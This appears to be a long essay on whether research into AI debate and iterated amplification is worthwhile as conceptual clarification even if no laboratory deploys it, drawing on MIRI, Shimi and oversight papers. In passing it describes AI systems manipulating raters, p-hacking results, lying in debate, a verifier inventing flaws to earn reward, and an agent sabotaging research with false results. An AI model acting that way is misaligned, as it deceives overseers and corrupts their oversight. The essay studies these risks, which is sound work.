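# Deconfusion as a justification for debate and amplification research that is never deployed

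## What deconfusion means and how debate and amplification work

Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate and iterated amplification in 2018 as ways to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a weaker judge picks the winner. In amplification, a person splits a hard question among many copies of a model and combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Theoretical and experimental work on both ideas has continued since, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a method in production.

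Debate and amplification research may be worth doing even if no laboratory ever trains a model with either method, because it clears up confusions about what people can check, what a model knows and what it means to oversee one. This kind of benefit is called deconfusion. Hardly anyone has made the whole case in one place, and some parts of it come from people who were defending something else.

### Supervision past the point where people can judge

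Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people ask in the way they mean it. Much of it happens in training, where a model produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and the training process adjusts the model towards higher scores. A program can score some tasks, such as a game of Go, which has a winner, or code, which either passes its tests or fails them. People can also score some tasks, including ones they could not perform themselves.

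*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks where neither works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One could wait several years to see how the economy did, but a model learns very slowly from such delayed feedback. One could instead score something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction, but Christiano and colleagues note that a system that pursues high ratings hard enough may learn to manipulate the people who give them.

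*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more current example. An AI agent carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences and submits a paper. It may have computed hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and written up whichever looked most surprising. Nobody told it not to, because nobody writes down every rule of sound research. An expert who reads only the finished paper would struggle to notice.

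Scalable oversight refers both to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot judge unaided and to the problem itself. Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions of the problem that differ in emphasis. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 about making good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Hiring more reviewers would help with a shortage of time, but not with a flaw that no reviewer can see. Debate and amplification mainly address the limits of reviewers' ability, though both also save reviewers' time by training a second model to imitate the human's part.

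### Deconfusion

The term "deconfusion" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the foundations of alignment. In a 2018 account of MIRI's research plans, Nate Soares defined it roughly as making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares illustrates deconfusion with infinity. At age ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to make 8 equal 0. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. Georg Cantor and others later developed the concepts that resolved the confusion, which any introduction to set theory now contains. Two collections have the same size if one can pair off their members with nothing left over. If one adds eight new items to the front of the list 1, 2, 3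 and so on, one can pair the new items with the numbers 1 to 8, and each old number n with n + 8. Nothing is left over, so adding eight items to an infinite list does not change its size.

Subtraction works differently. If you remove infinitely many whole numbers from the set of all whole numbers, you may be left with none, eight, or infinitely many, depending on which ones you remove. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no definite size, so the step that seemed to prove that 8 equals 0 is invalid. The better concepts show that the child's second question has no answer.

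By the age of twenty, Soares could think about infinity without the confusion, though he had done none of the work and doesn't claim to have Cantor's talent. For research without a product, the most important part of this example is that he benefited just by learning the concepts, without needing a device.

Cantor's concepts are a somewhat favourable example, because mathematicians have proofs and more than a century of use to show that they are sound. For MIRI's own work, Soares conceded that outsiders had to recognise the deconfusion "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations. He was also writing about MIRI's theories, such as logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In a footnote, he praises Paul Christiano, a co-author of both 2018 proposals, for working directly on the core problems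 of alignment, but he does not say there that debate or amplification had deconfused anybody.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, explain their game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Two AI agents see the question. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The human judge can compare two destinations but has not thought through every place on earth, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent gives up because it doesn't expect anything more it could say to change the judge's mind. The judge then picks a winner, and training rewards the winner exactly as much as it penalises the loser.

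Each reply attacks one weak point in the opponent's last statement, rather than listing everything relevant to a holiday, such as the beaches, the February weather, and the price of flights. An agent that drops its line of argument loses. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no… Hawaii!", Bob should have won, because Bali was a sufficient reply to her suggestion of Alaska. The full justification for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one path through it. The judge is like a novice at Go who cannot say which opening move is best but can count the score after two strong players have finished a game.

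Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a single debate transcript proves little by itself. A debater's apparent win is evidence for its answer only if the opponent would have raised the best available objection. This is why debate is a training method. Over many rounds, a model that gets away with weak arguments should meet a copy of itself that has learned to expose them. After training, the model can state its answer without a debate.

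All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Neither agent lies in the holiday exchange, so a second example better shows why that might be true. Alice and Bob can see a photograph that the judge cannot, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Alice says, truthfully, that the picture is of a cat and that a certain small rectangle has its green eye at the centre. Bob, defending "dog", says the green is a blade of grass. Alice points out that there should then be green above or below it too, so Bob needs another lie to cover the first. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

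The researchers played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult once the players knew what they were doing. But *AI safety via debate* acknowledges that one can easily believe debate works for questions about cats and dogs and remain sceptical that it works for moral questions. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and some disputes depend on concepts the judge lacks. The paper says that whether its central claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Its mathematical results describe how much a limited judge could settle if both agents played perfectly, and they assume that these difficulties don't arise.

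Debate also differs from the way most people use AI today. The 2026 paper *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* contrasts it with the usual case, in which a user decides whether to accept one model's answer with no opponent present. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy when they use it as a baseline in experiments.

### Amplification

In the Filan interview, Barnes also uses the holiday question to explain amplification. The person asks for help with parts of the question instead of hearing two sides. One assistant looks up the cost of flights, another the climate of each place, and a third the travel restrictions. The person reads the replies and decides. Each assistant is a copy of the model being trained. The model then learns to predict, from the original question alone, the answer that the person and the copies reached together.

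After that step, the model can do alone roughly what previously took a small team. The person now gets copies of the improved model, which can handle harder subquestions, and the process repeats. Christiano and colleagues describe starting with a model that answers at random. Its help is useless at first, so the person answers a few easy questions unaided and the model learns to copy those answers. Once the model can answer easy questions, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of people. With three subquestions to every question, a tree ten levels deep has 59,049 questions at the bottom, but nobody has to write out the whole tree.

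A more serious example in the paper is the choice between two designs for a city's public transport. The person asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Each question divides further into questions about likely usage, delays, disruption during construction and so on. When combining the answers, the person has to decide how much reliability is worth in money, or which risks are acceptable, and no outside measure settles that. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn these values as it learns the skill.

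Amplification assumes that a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model has something better than itself to learn from. But this works only if separate answers to the parts of a question combine into a better answer to the whole. The 2018 experiments could not test that for realistic questions. They used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a small network, and a hand-written program split up the problems in place of a person. Christiano and colleagues said the results gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

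*AI safety via debate* says that debate came out of an attempt to understand amplification better. In theory the two methods have similar power, but they have different requirements. Debate requires lying to be harder than arguing against a lie. Amplification in its basic form requires lying to be harder than *questioning* a lie. A human has to think up the questions, and on some topics no human may be able to think of the one that would expose the flaw. Debate can also be much shallower. If the judge can only compare places in pairs, choosing the best of 1,024 destinations takes amplification about ten levels of comparison, while in a debate Alice names one place and Bob only has to name a better one.

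In a simplified account that Barnes gave Filan and credited to Christiano, debate and amplification both aim for the overseer to know everything the model knows. The overseer could then ask the model whether it was deceiving anyone and expect to find out. Barnes was more confident that this would be enough for safety than that it was necessary. Neither method helps when the model itself lacks the knowledge, as with a robot that walks off a cliff because it doesn't know what cliffs are. Barnes also thought debate was poor at drawing out rules of thumb whose only support is that they worked across all the training data, because no short exchange can check that.

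### The argument in four premises

Deployment here means a laboratory using a technique to train or supervise a model that people rely on. The strongest version of the argument for doing this research without any prospect of deployment needs four premises.

1. The research removed a confusion. People can now state or answer some question about oversight that they used to get wrong or could not put clearly. The sections on arguments too large to check, on hidden flaws, on amplification and on the experiments supply the evidence, and the section on theory that cannot fail asks what would count against it.
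2. The gain survives if nobody ever uses the technique. The case for conceptual clarity without a product defends this premise, and the case for judging oversight research by its use disputes it.
3. The gain changes what other people do or believe. This is the main target of the objections that the benefit is too indirect and that theory may reassure people who ought to stay worried.
4. The gain is worth more than the researchers' next best work. The case for judging research by its use presses hardest here, and the final section returns to it.

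No single author in this debate should get credit for all four. Soares's infinity example supports the claim that the gain survives and shows how it can reach other people, but it is about mathematics. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in the hope that people would use it, and they worried that developers would be less likely to adopt it if it made models weaker. Their paper still contains a small piece of evidence for the argument, because thinking about amplification led to debate before anyone had used either method. But Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers, so the example shows researchers clarifying their own thoughts and is little evidence about whether anyone else's changed.

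The premises can also fail separately, with different consequences. If the research cleared up a real confusion but only a handful of specialists noticed, it succeeded as scholarship but did not contribute to safety. If every premise holds except the one comparing this research with other work, the research did some good, but the researchers should have worked on something else.

That comparison depends heavily on how much time there is. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. This could be a reason to value understanding that carries over from one approach to the next. But Christiano also sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. In that case, a concept that needs a decade to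 spread would arrive too late. The comparison also depends on what else the same researchers could work on. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI-written code threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. If they are right, checking whether engineers understand the code they approve may be a better use of a year than refining the rules of a debate. Experts also disagree about how hard the underlying problem is. In a public exchange in August 2026, written up by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

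### Two readings of "never ships"

The claim that debate or amplification "never ships" can mean either that nobody uses the method as its designers described it or that nobody uses any part of it. If laboratories use some part, the research may have been beneficial through that use, and deconfusion is only a supplementary justification. If they use none of it, any benefit has to come from how the research changes what people think and then do.

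Bodkin and colleagues find no documented case of a whole protocol being used in production, but there could be undocumented ones. A model trained through debate answers questions without debating, and amplification discards the tree of subquestions once training ends. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a finished product whether its maker used either method, and has to rely on what laboratories disclose.

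Parts of the methods, however, have been used in practice. Li and colleagues say that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has relied on a "debate-like" protocol. Their example is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One model writes a proof and another, the verifier, lists its flaws and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the verifier earned its reward by matching human experts' scores, which meant it could invent flaws and still earn the full reward if its score was right. So the team trained a third model to check whether the alleged flaws were real. The average quality of the criticisms, as rated by that third model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

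Criticism of criticism is recognisably an idea from debate, but much of the rest of debate is missing. The verifier does not win when the author of the proof loses, no two agents defend rival answers, and the experts' scores gave the training a fixed reference that debate has to do without. The resemblance also does not show that debate research contributed to this result. That would require evidence that the DeepSeek team took something from it, and the label "debate-like" comes from Li and colleagues, not from that team.

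Amplification, too, can be used either to oversee models or to make them more capable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by Toby Ord, explains the loop through AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations to choose a move, its neural network learned to predict the results of the search, and the improved network then guided a better search. By the end, the network could play at roughly the level of a human professional without any search. Ord credits Christiano with finding the same idea independently, in the context of AI safety, but discusses it as a way to make language models more capable, perhaps very quickly. That use leaves out the person who, in amplification, defines a good answer by splitting the question and weighing the replies. Go needs no such person because its rules define winning.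 A laboratory could run Ord's loop at full scale without the oversight, so even wide use of this part of the method would not show that the research had made anyone safer.

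## The case for conceptual clarity without a product

The infinity example shows that a person can benefit from a concept without building anything, but not that alignment involves the same kind of confusion or that removing it would make anyone safer. Nate Soares argued for both in the 2018 account of MIRI's plans, which he signed but several colleagues helped write. He said MIRI's researchers did not expect their results to tell engineers how to build a well-aligned AI. They wanted to sort out what people mean by words such as "alignment" and "optimization", so that whoever later built powerful AI could see the problem clearly.

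### Naming the problem

Soares notes that evolution produced human intelligence without any concept of intelligence, and infers that developers could also reach powerful AI by trial and error, keeping whatever works. But the resulting system may pursue something other than what its makers selected it for, just as people use birth control even though natural selection favoured those who passed on their genes. Soares thinks that developers need better concepts to aim such a system at a goal they choose, and that nobody had those concepts in 2018.

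Soares tries to state one of the missing concepts and fails, which is probably his best evidence that it was missing. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, were never going to take over the world, partly because they reasoned only about a board. Some difficulties of alignment seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. The possibilities the system considers need not literally include the universe as it is, because ancient people reasoned well without knowing that physical equations describe the universe. Perhaps the system must contain a small model of the whole of reality, but then one has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's beliefs about a forest full of spirits count as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares suspects that even these questions are badly put. He concludes that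 "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that nobody could yet name this one.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) makes a more modest version of the same argument. It proposes research questions about possible trade-offs between the goals that people group under "alignment", and points out that nobody can state those questions precisely without first separating the goals. But it concedes that once the goals are separated, someone still has to find out empirically whether they conflict.

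Soares also argues that people can pass clear concepts on to others, but mostly can't pass on intuitions. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and invented a formal language for it, which, according to Soares, reduced those hundreds of pages to three lines. Archimedes did useful work in what we now call calculus, but it took thousands of years before anyone put calculus into a form that could be taught. Soares says both fields could grow quickly only after someone had formalized the intuition.

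These examples support the claim about passing concepts on better than the claim that one must name a problem before solving it, because Faraday and Archimedes both got real results while their ideas were still hard to state. Soares also discusses only cases that worked out. A fair test would include intuitions that researchers held for decades but nobody ever formalised.

Soares gives one example from AI. In 1998, he says, conversations about the risks of advanced AI went in circles. Serious people said that intelligence was an incoherent concept, that the economy was already superintelligent, or that one could always unplug the machine. By 2018, he says, a fourteen-year-old could get past these objections by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Soares adds that machine-learning researchers started to take the subject seriously only after its main proponents had clarified their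 own ideas. If so, clearer concepts changed what other people believed without any product. But AI also improved greatly over those twenty years, which would have made researchers more willing to listen, and Soares doesn't try to separate the two causes.

Soares also gives the example of probability theory. An engineer can write a program that sorts pictures of cats from other pictures without thinking much about probability theory, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. He used the example to warn that clearer concepts that could help people align AI might also help them build it faster, and that nobody can easily tell in advance which insights would do so. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private by default, partly for this reason and partly because half-finished ideas are of little use to outsiders, who would do better to wait for the finished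 versions.

Soares wrote that private findings would eventually have to reach the people who build AI. His argument therefore supports research by people who make no product themselves, but it still depends on somebody eventually using what they learned.

### What MIRI claimed to have clarified

Soares says that MIRI had "some history of success" at this kind of work, "according to me, at least". He credits MIRI with helping people understand that accidents with advanced AI are an important risk, and that an aligned AI is possible in theory. The second point rests partly on an argument about Gandhi, who does not want to kill and so would refuse a pill that made him want to. By the same reasoning, an AI with good goals would by default try to keep them. Soares also lists early statements of particular problems, such as corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it or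 switch it off. The rest of his list is mostly mathematics, including logical induction and several theories of rational decision.

Soares says that machine-learning researchers don't use logical induction and that MIRI never meant them to. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory, however impractical, of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now somebody could. The logical induction paper was evidence of that progress, and its authors became less confused by writing it.

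Soares conceded that outsiders have little besides abstract arguments by which to judge such progress. His reason, which applies well beyond MIRI, is that a good clarification usually sounds obvious once someone has stated it. A trivial remark sounds obvious too, so unless the researchers wrote down what people used to get wrong, a reader cannot tell whether they have cleared up a confusion or said something everybody knew. Soares knew of no venue in AI that would publish a result of the form "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y", and he apologised that his own academic papers did a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about.

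### Useful or necessary

MIRI's research on highly reliable agent designs is an attempt to understand agents that are part of the world they reason about. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) reviewed published and informal writing on this agenda and consulted people who had taken a position on it. They found that participants disagreed about how the research was supposed to make AI safer. Rice and Manheim distinguished four arguments for the research, and found that some supporters used more than one or left it unclear which they meant.

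The weakest justification is incidental utility, the view that the research has some value because it improves people's understanding of something relevant to safety. Rice and Manheim give the example of Wei Dai, who argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI that makes decisions in a flawed way might fail. Dai did not compare this work with other kinds of research.

According to the argument that Rice and Manheim call "deconfusion", becoming less confused about agency will help people align AI, and there is no hope of aligning it otherwise. This is a much stronger claim than that the activity of the same name is useful. The argument doesn't require a finished theory, since becoming much less confused than before may be enough.

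The remaining two arguments are special cases that do require an exact theory. Precise specification requires a theory good enough to build at least one advanced AI from the ground up in a way its makers understand. Prediction requires a theory that lets us predict roughly how any AI will behave, including one built by methods nobody understands. Rice and Manheim express the difference in logical notation. If *P*(*x*) means that we can satisfactorily understand and predict how the AI system *x* will act, then precise specification needs a theory that makes *P*(*x*) true for some *x*, and prediction needs one that makes it true for every *x*. They found no MIRI researcher who made the prediction argument, though some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. The researcher John Wentworth did make it about his own work.

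Incidental utility is easier to defend because one example of the research teaching someone something relevant is enough. An opponent has to show that there are no such examples, or that the research did more harm than good. But incidental utility is also a much weaker claim. It doesn't help a donor who can fund only one team choose which, since almost any competent AI research improves somebody's understanding of something. Rice and Manheim leave it out of their summary of the conditions under which MIRI's agenda would be promising, because it supports a different conclusion.

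Of the four premises set out earlier, incidental utility covers the claims that the research removed a confusion and that this does some good. It leaves open whether the researchers should have worked on something else. The necessity argument doesn't fully settle that question either, because necessary research can still be too hard to finish in time, and then the researchers may do more good by trying to gain time.

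The necessity argument for debate and amplification would have to be that nobody can align AI without the understanding gained from studying them. Neither Soares nor Rice and Manheim make a claim like that. On Rice and Manheim's map of the field, iterated amplification is a separate approach from MIRI's, and one of the replies they collect is that other agendas also clear up confusion. That reply allows debate and amplification to count as sources of clarity, but it also makes them harder to call indispensable. Anyone who defends them for their concepts is in practice defending their incidental utility, and needs a separate argument that the concepts were worth the researchers' time.

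### Deconfusion with an application in mind

*Deconfusion*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, gives the word a narrow sense, for MIRI's branch of alignment research, and a broad sense that applies to any subject. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi argued for a broad sense in June 2021. His doctoral thesis had examined an existing way of describing networks of cooperating computers. He made its relation to more familiar models rigorous and identified what it left out. He proposed almost no new algorithms or impossibility results, and neither his advisers nor his reviewers were sure what to make of the thesis. He later decided that this work had been deconfusion.

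Shimi defines deconfusion as dissolving a confusion by reducing it to ideas that people understand better, "with an application in mind". Signs of such confusion include people saying one thing and later the opposite, sliding between two meanings of a word without noticing, or disagreeing without ever finding the question their disagreement depends on. He excludes the confusion of someone who hasn't read the right textbook. By that standard, the mathematicians of 1700 needed deconfusion about infinity, but Soares at age ten did not, because a book could have resolved his confusion.

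The application matters because it determines which version of a vague idea the researcher should look for. Shimi wants the version that helps with the task, not the concept's true essence. When some early readers complained that some deconfusion has no application, he answered that anything can count as one, including curiosity. This makes his definition hard to object to, but it also means the word "application" excludes nothing by itself. Having an application becomes a real requirement only when researchers say beforehand what they want the concept for.

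Shimi sorts what deconfusion produces into handles, languages and translations. A handle explains the confusing concept in clearer terms, and can be a formula, a list of examples or even a story. In one of his examples, from amplification, the aim is for an AI to act on what a person would conclude after thinking as long and as carefully as possible. That idea is vague, and Christiano's handle for it is HCH, an imagined person who answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on without end. Whether HCH captures good judgement is still open to dispute, but it allows definite questions, such as whether mistakes would build up as answers pass from copy to copy.

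Researchers need a new language when the same missing ideas keep blocking one handle after another. Shimi's example is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others. It divided alignment into the problem of training a model towards the right objective and the problem of getting the trained model to actually pursue that objective. With this vocabulary, one can say in a sentence that Soares's remark about evolution and birth control is about the second problem.

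A translation connects a confusing idea to clearer ideas that already exist in another field. Shimi compares this to a programmer who struggles to write a function and then realises that an existing library contains it under another name. He knew of some examples from computer science but none from alignment.

On this account, a handle is good if it fits the intuitions that people started with and helps with the application, and a language is good if people can build good handles with it. Shimi had wanted to call his essay a deconfusion of "deconfusion", but after talking to Soares he agreed that it fell short of this standard, because he had not yet shown that it helped anyone do the work better.

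### How far to formalise

A commenter on Shimi's work disagreed that deconfusion needs an application. In the commenter's experience, it usually starts when somebody notices that people keep using a word in conflicting ways. It then turns a fuzzy idea into a well-specified one, and the natural test of success is formalization. If you have completely deconfused a concept, you should be able to write it down as mathematics, or write a computer program that has the property in question. The program doesn't need to be useful, because you write it to check whether you understand the idea as well as you think you do. The commenter therefore expected good research to produce many formal definitions that look premature or unnecessary to outsiders.

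Shimi agreed with nearly all of this, including that one can write a fully deconfused concept down as a mathematical model. His one reservation was that people can benefit long before that point, and for some purposes never need to reach it. Both sides now agree on what complete success looks like and disagree only about how much to value partial success, which is the only kind most alignment concepts have had.

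That August, Shimi (2021), in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, described what goes wrong when researchers formalise too early. A researcher tired of vague discussion writes down a quick mathematical definition, feels relieved to be doing mathematics again, and starts proving things about it. But the definition may not match the original idea. Shimi had done this himself with "goal-directedness", the property of behaving as if one has a goal, until Wentworth pointed out the problem. He had also published an argument that he could clarify the concept without looking at applications, but later decided he was wrong.

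Shimi suggests assuming that a definition is wrong and looking for where it fails. He also suggests making several toy models that contradict each other, to avoid becoming attached to any one of them. Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at MIRI, told him that he deliberately keeps ideas vague until they take a formal shape. In a comment, Wentworth recommended trying a definition on at least three uses that differ as much as possible. Shimi adds that people trained in philosophy or the social sciences, where formal models are rarer, probably need the opposite advice.

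Debate researchers risk losing sight of the original problem, because debate is a game and games are easy to formalise. They can define the judge as a computer with limited running time and prove theorems about what two perfect players could convince it of. The theorems may be correct and interesting, but as they accumulate, it becomes easier to forget that the judge in the original problem was a person with prejudices and limited time. Irving and colleagues kept this in mind in 2018, when they said that their central claim about lying had to be tested empirically.

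### Concepts found while studying a protocol

Soares was writing about agency and optimization, and none of his examples is a method for supervising AI. Shimi explicitly excluded proposed solutions when a reader asked whether there was any good alignment research he would not call deconfusion. One of his examples was recursive reward modeling, a close relative of amplification in which people train models to help them evaluate the next, more capable model. By that standard, debate and amplification as training methods are not deconfusion, because they are attempts to solve a problem.

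But Shimi also said that a proposal may contain some deconfusion at the start, and that studying it may reveal new confusions. The argument for research without deployment has to rely on a proposal's concepts. One rough way to find them is to imagine that nobody will ever run the protocol and ask what would still be worth knowing. A rule that stops a debater from stalling would be worthless. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a few flaws that neither debater can locate. That idea would still matter to anyone who has to check a long proof or complicated accounts. HCH would also still be worth studying, because one can ask what a large group of people could work out when each sees only a small part of a question, whether or not anyone trains a model to imitate them.

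Studying amplification exposed the confusion in one concept on Shimi's own list but did not resolve it. Christiano's work often relies on this concept, an overseer who knows everything the model knows. Shimi thought it badly needed deconfusion and pointed to difficulties that Daniel Filan had recently raised. Exposing the confusion is still useful, because people can now see that a phrase they relied on has no settled meaning. But this is less than the first of the four premises requires, since nobody can yet state the question properly.

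The history of cryptography gives a reason to expect this kind of work to produce concepts. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence is a new nonprofit whose founders include Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs. It describes early encryption as a cycle in which people invented schemes, broke them and patched them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined what security means and invented methods that met the definition. The definitions and methods developed together, so that "a new protocol may reveal the right concept". Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, let you convince somebody that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, but "revealing nothing" was vague. Cryptographers settled on defining it to mean that the other party could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole exchange alone. It is hard to see how anyone would have reached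 this definition by thinking about the word "knowledge" without a protocol to study.

Cryptography supports the claim that protocols can generate concepts, but it is much weaker evidence that the concepts would have been as good if nobody had ever used the protocols. Cryptographers' definitions have survived decades of attempts to break the systems that relied on them. RESI also plans to test its most promising constructions in real systems.

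*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a more recent example from alignment itself. It describes work at the Alignment Research Center on estimating how often a model will fail catastrophically. The researchers want to infer this from the model's internal structure, without waiting for a failure in testing. Winer says that progress on concrete technical problems gave them more clarity about the big picture, which then led to more technical progress. This is one insider's view of a programme that uses neither debate nor amplification, but in his account the concepts came out of work on something specific, as the argument requires.

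MIRI also paid for some thinking about debate and amplification. Its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) includes Hubinger's summary of his year there, much of which he spent thinking about debate. He came up with two alternative versions of debate, and also examined alignment proposals using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the computing resources they require. The new versions of debate are proposed solutions, so Shimi would not count them. The complexity work looks more like the translation Shimi could not find an example of, because it turns a vague question about how much a weak overseer can check into one that an established field has methods for answering.

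Hubinger's biggest project that year was an overview of eleven proposals for building safe AI, which Shimi gave as an example of work that is not deconfusion. That seems too strict. Hubinger assessed every proposal using the same questions, including whether it trains the model towards the right objective and whether the trained model would pursue that objective. A reader who rejects all eleven proposals can still use those questions to assess others.

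### How MIRI's bet turned out

In 2018, Soares was optimistic about research directions that MIRI had started the year before. Its researchers were looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand and align from the beginning, as an alternative to today's method of adjusting a neural network step by step. He wrote that none of them expected the research to fail soon, and that some hoped it would eventually give them a way to work on every basic problem of alignment.

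In MIRI's 2020 update, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He said he did not know whether the fault lay in how they carried out the research, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They lost hope partly because they thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline and this work was moving too slowly to meet it. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

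MIRI's older work on agency continued for a while. The 2020 update singled out new mathematical frameworks by Garrabrant and by Vanessa Kosoy as the most interesting public research of the year, and explained that progress often stalls because researchers are looking at a problem in the wrong way. But MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with the Agent Foundations team, which did this research. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. The leadership praised the team's work, but decided against giving the team a different focus or letting it continue as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella. By the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) wrote that technical research had been its main focus until about 2022, and that it now focused on raising the alarm about the race to superintelligence.

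This does not refute Soares's argument. He and Yudkowsky gave up mainly because they expected to run out of time, and a concept can be valuable even if nobody will find it soon enough. The 2017 programme was also an odd test of clarity for its own sake, because it aimed to provide foundations for building an AI. It could fail at that and still have taught its researchers something.

In 2018, Soares based his optimism about the 2017 work partly on how promising it felt from the inside and on how one line of inquiry kept opening up another. By 2020 he could not rule out that the theory was wrong. If the people doing the research can be that mistaken about their progress, a debate researcher's feeling of having understood something should not carry much weight without other evidence. Most of the 2017 work was also private, so outsiders had little chance to find the mistake or save whatever was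 sound. Debate and amplification researchers have published much more, which gives their concepts a better chance of reaching other people, including someone who can show that they are wrong.

MIRI's older and more public work may have done better. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee was defending a fundraiser, so was hardly a neutral judge. Even if the claim is right, it is only about how people discuss agency, and the employee gave no example of a developer who built or tested an AI differently because of the team's ideas.

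## The case for judging oversight research by its use

Unlike MIRI's researchers, people who work on debate mostly hope engineers will learn from their results how to build a well-aligned AI. Developers need a way to score answers that nobody can check, and the usual case for debate is that it might provide one.

Two talks published by FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, are typical. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* says that people need help from AI to give useful feedback on an AI's long report about public policy or a scientific experiment when they don't understand the science or its implications. Debate is one way to organise that help. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* presents debates between AIs, moderated by a person, as a possible way to get truthful answers. According to Patel, Christiano also thinks that better graders, which score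 a model's answers in training, will help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will work out the rest.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gave a similar justification in a 2024 discussion. He usually thinks about making methods like debate work until AI makes human workers obsolete, rather than until superintelligence. He thought they could plausibly work beyond that point if people eventually let a powerful AI act as the judge. His critic feared that such work would falsely reassure developers, but Shah thought that research towards a specific recipe for safe AI does more good than harm. He had considered how much people would pay for safety, how much time was left and whether stronger measures were feasible, and was pessimistic mainly about the last. Justifying research as deconfusion also requires a comparison like this, to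 show that the concepts were worth the researchers' time.

A big advantage of judging research by its use is that other people can do the judging. They can check whether a training method gives developers better scores than they had before. A researcher's own sense of having understood something is a much worse guide, as MIRI found with its 2017 programme. The disadvantage is that the judgement may come late. Debate is meant for systems that know more than their supervisors, so a laboratory could reasonably ignore it for years and then need it badly.

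### What it would take to rely on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company would have to show before it could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Irving is one of the paper's four authors, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also published the sketch as a forum post that readers could comment on.

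In their example, an AI company uses an agent to do AI research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, on a task that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The agent might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. To argue that it won't, the company has to defend four claims: the agent has learned to debate well, debating well means being mostly honest, the agent will stay honest once it is in use, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. "Honest" here just means giving correct answers.

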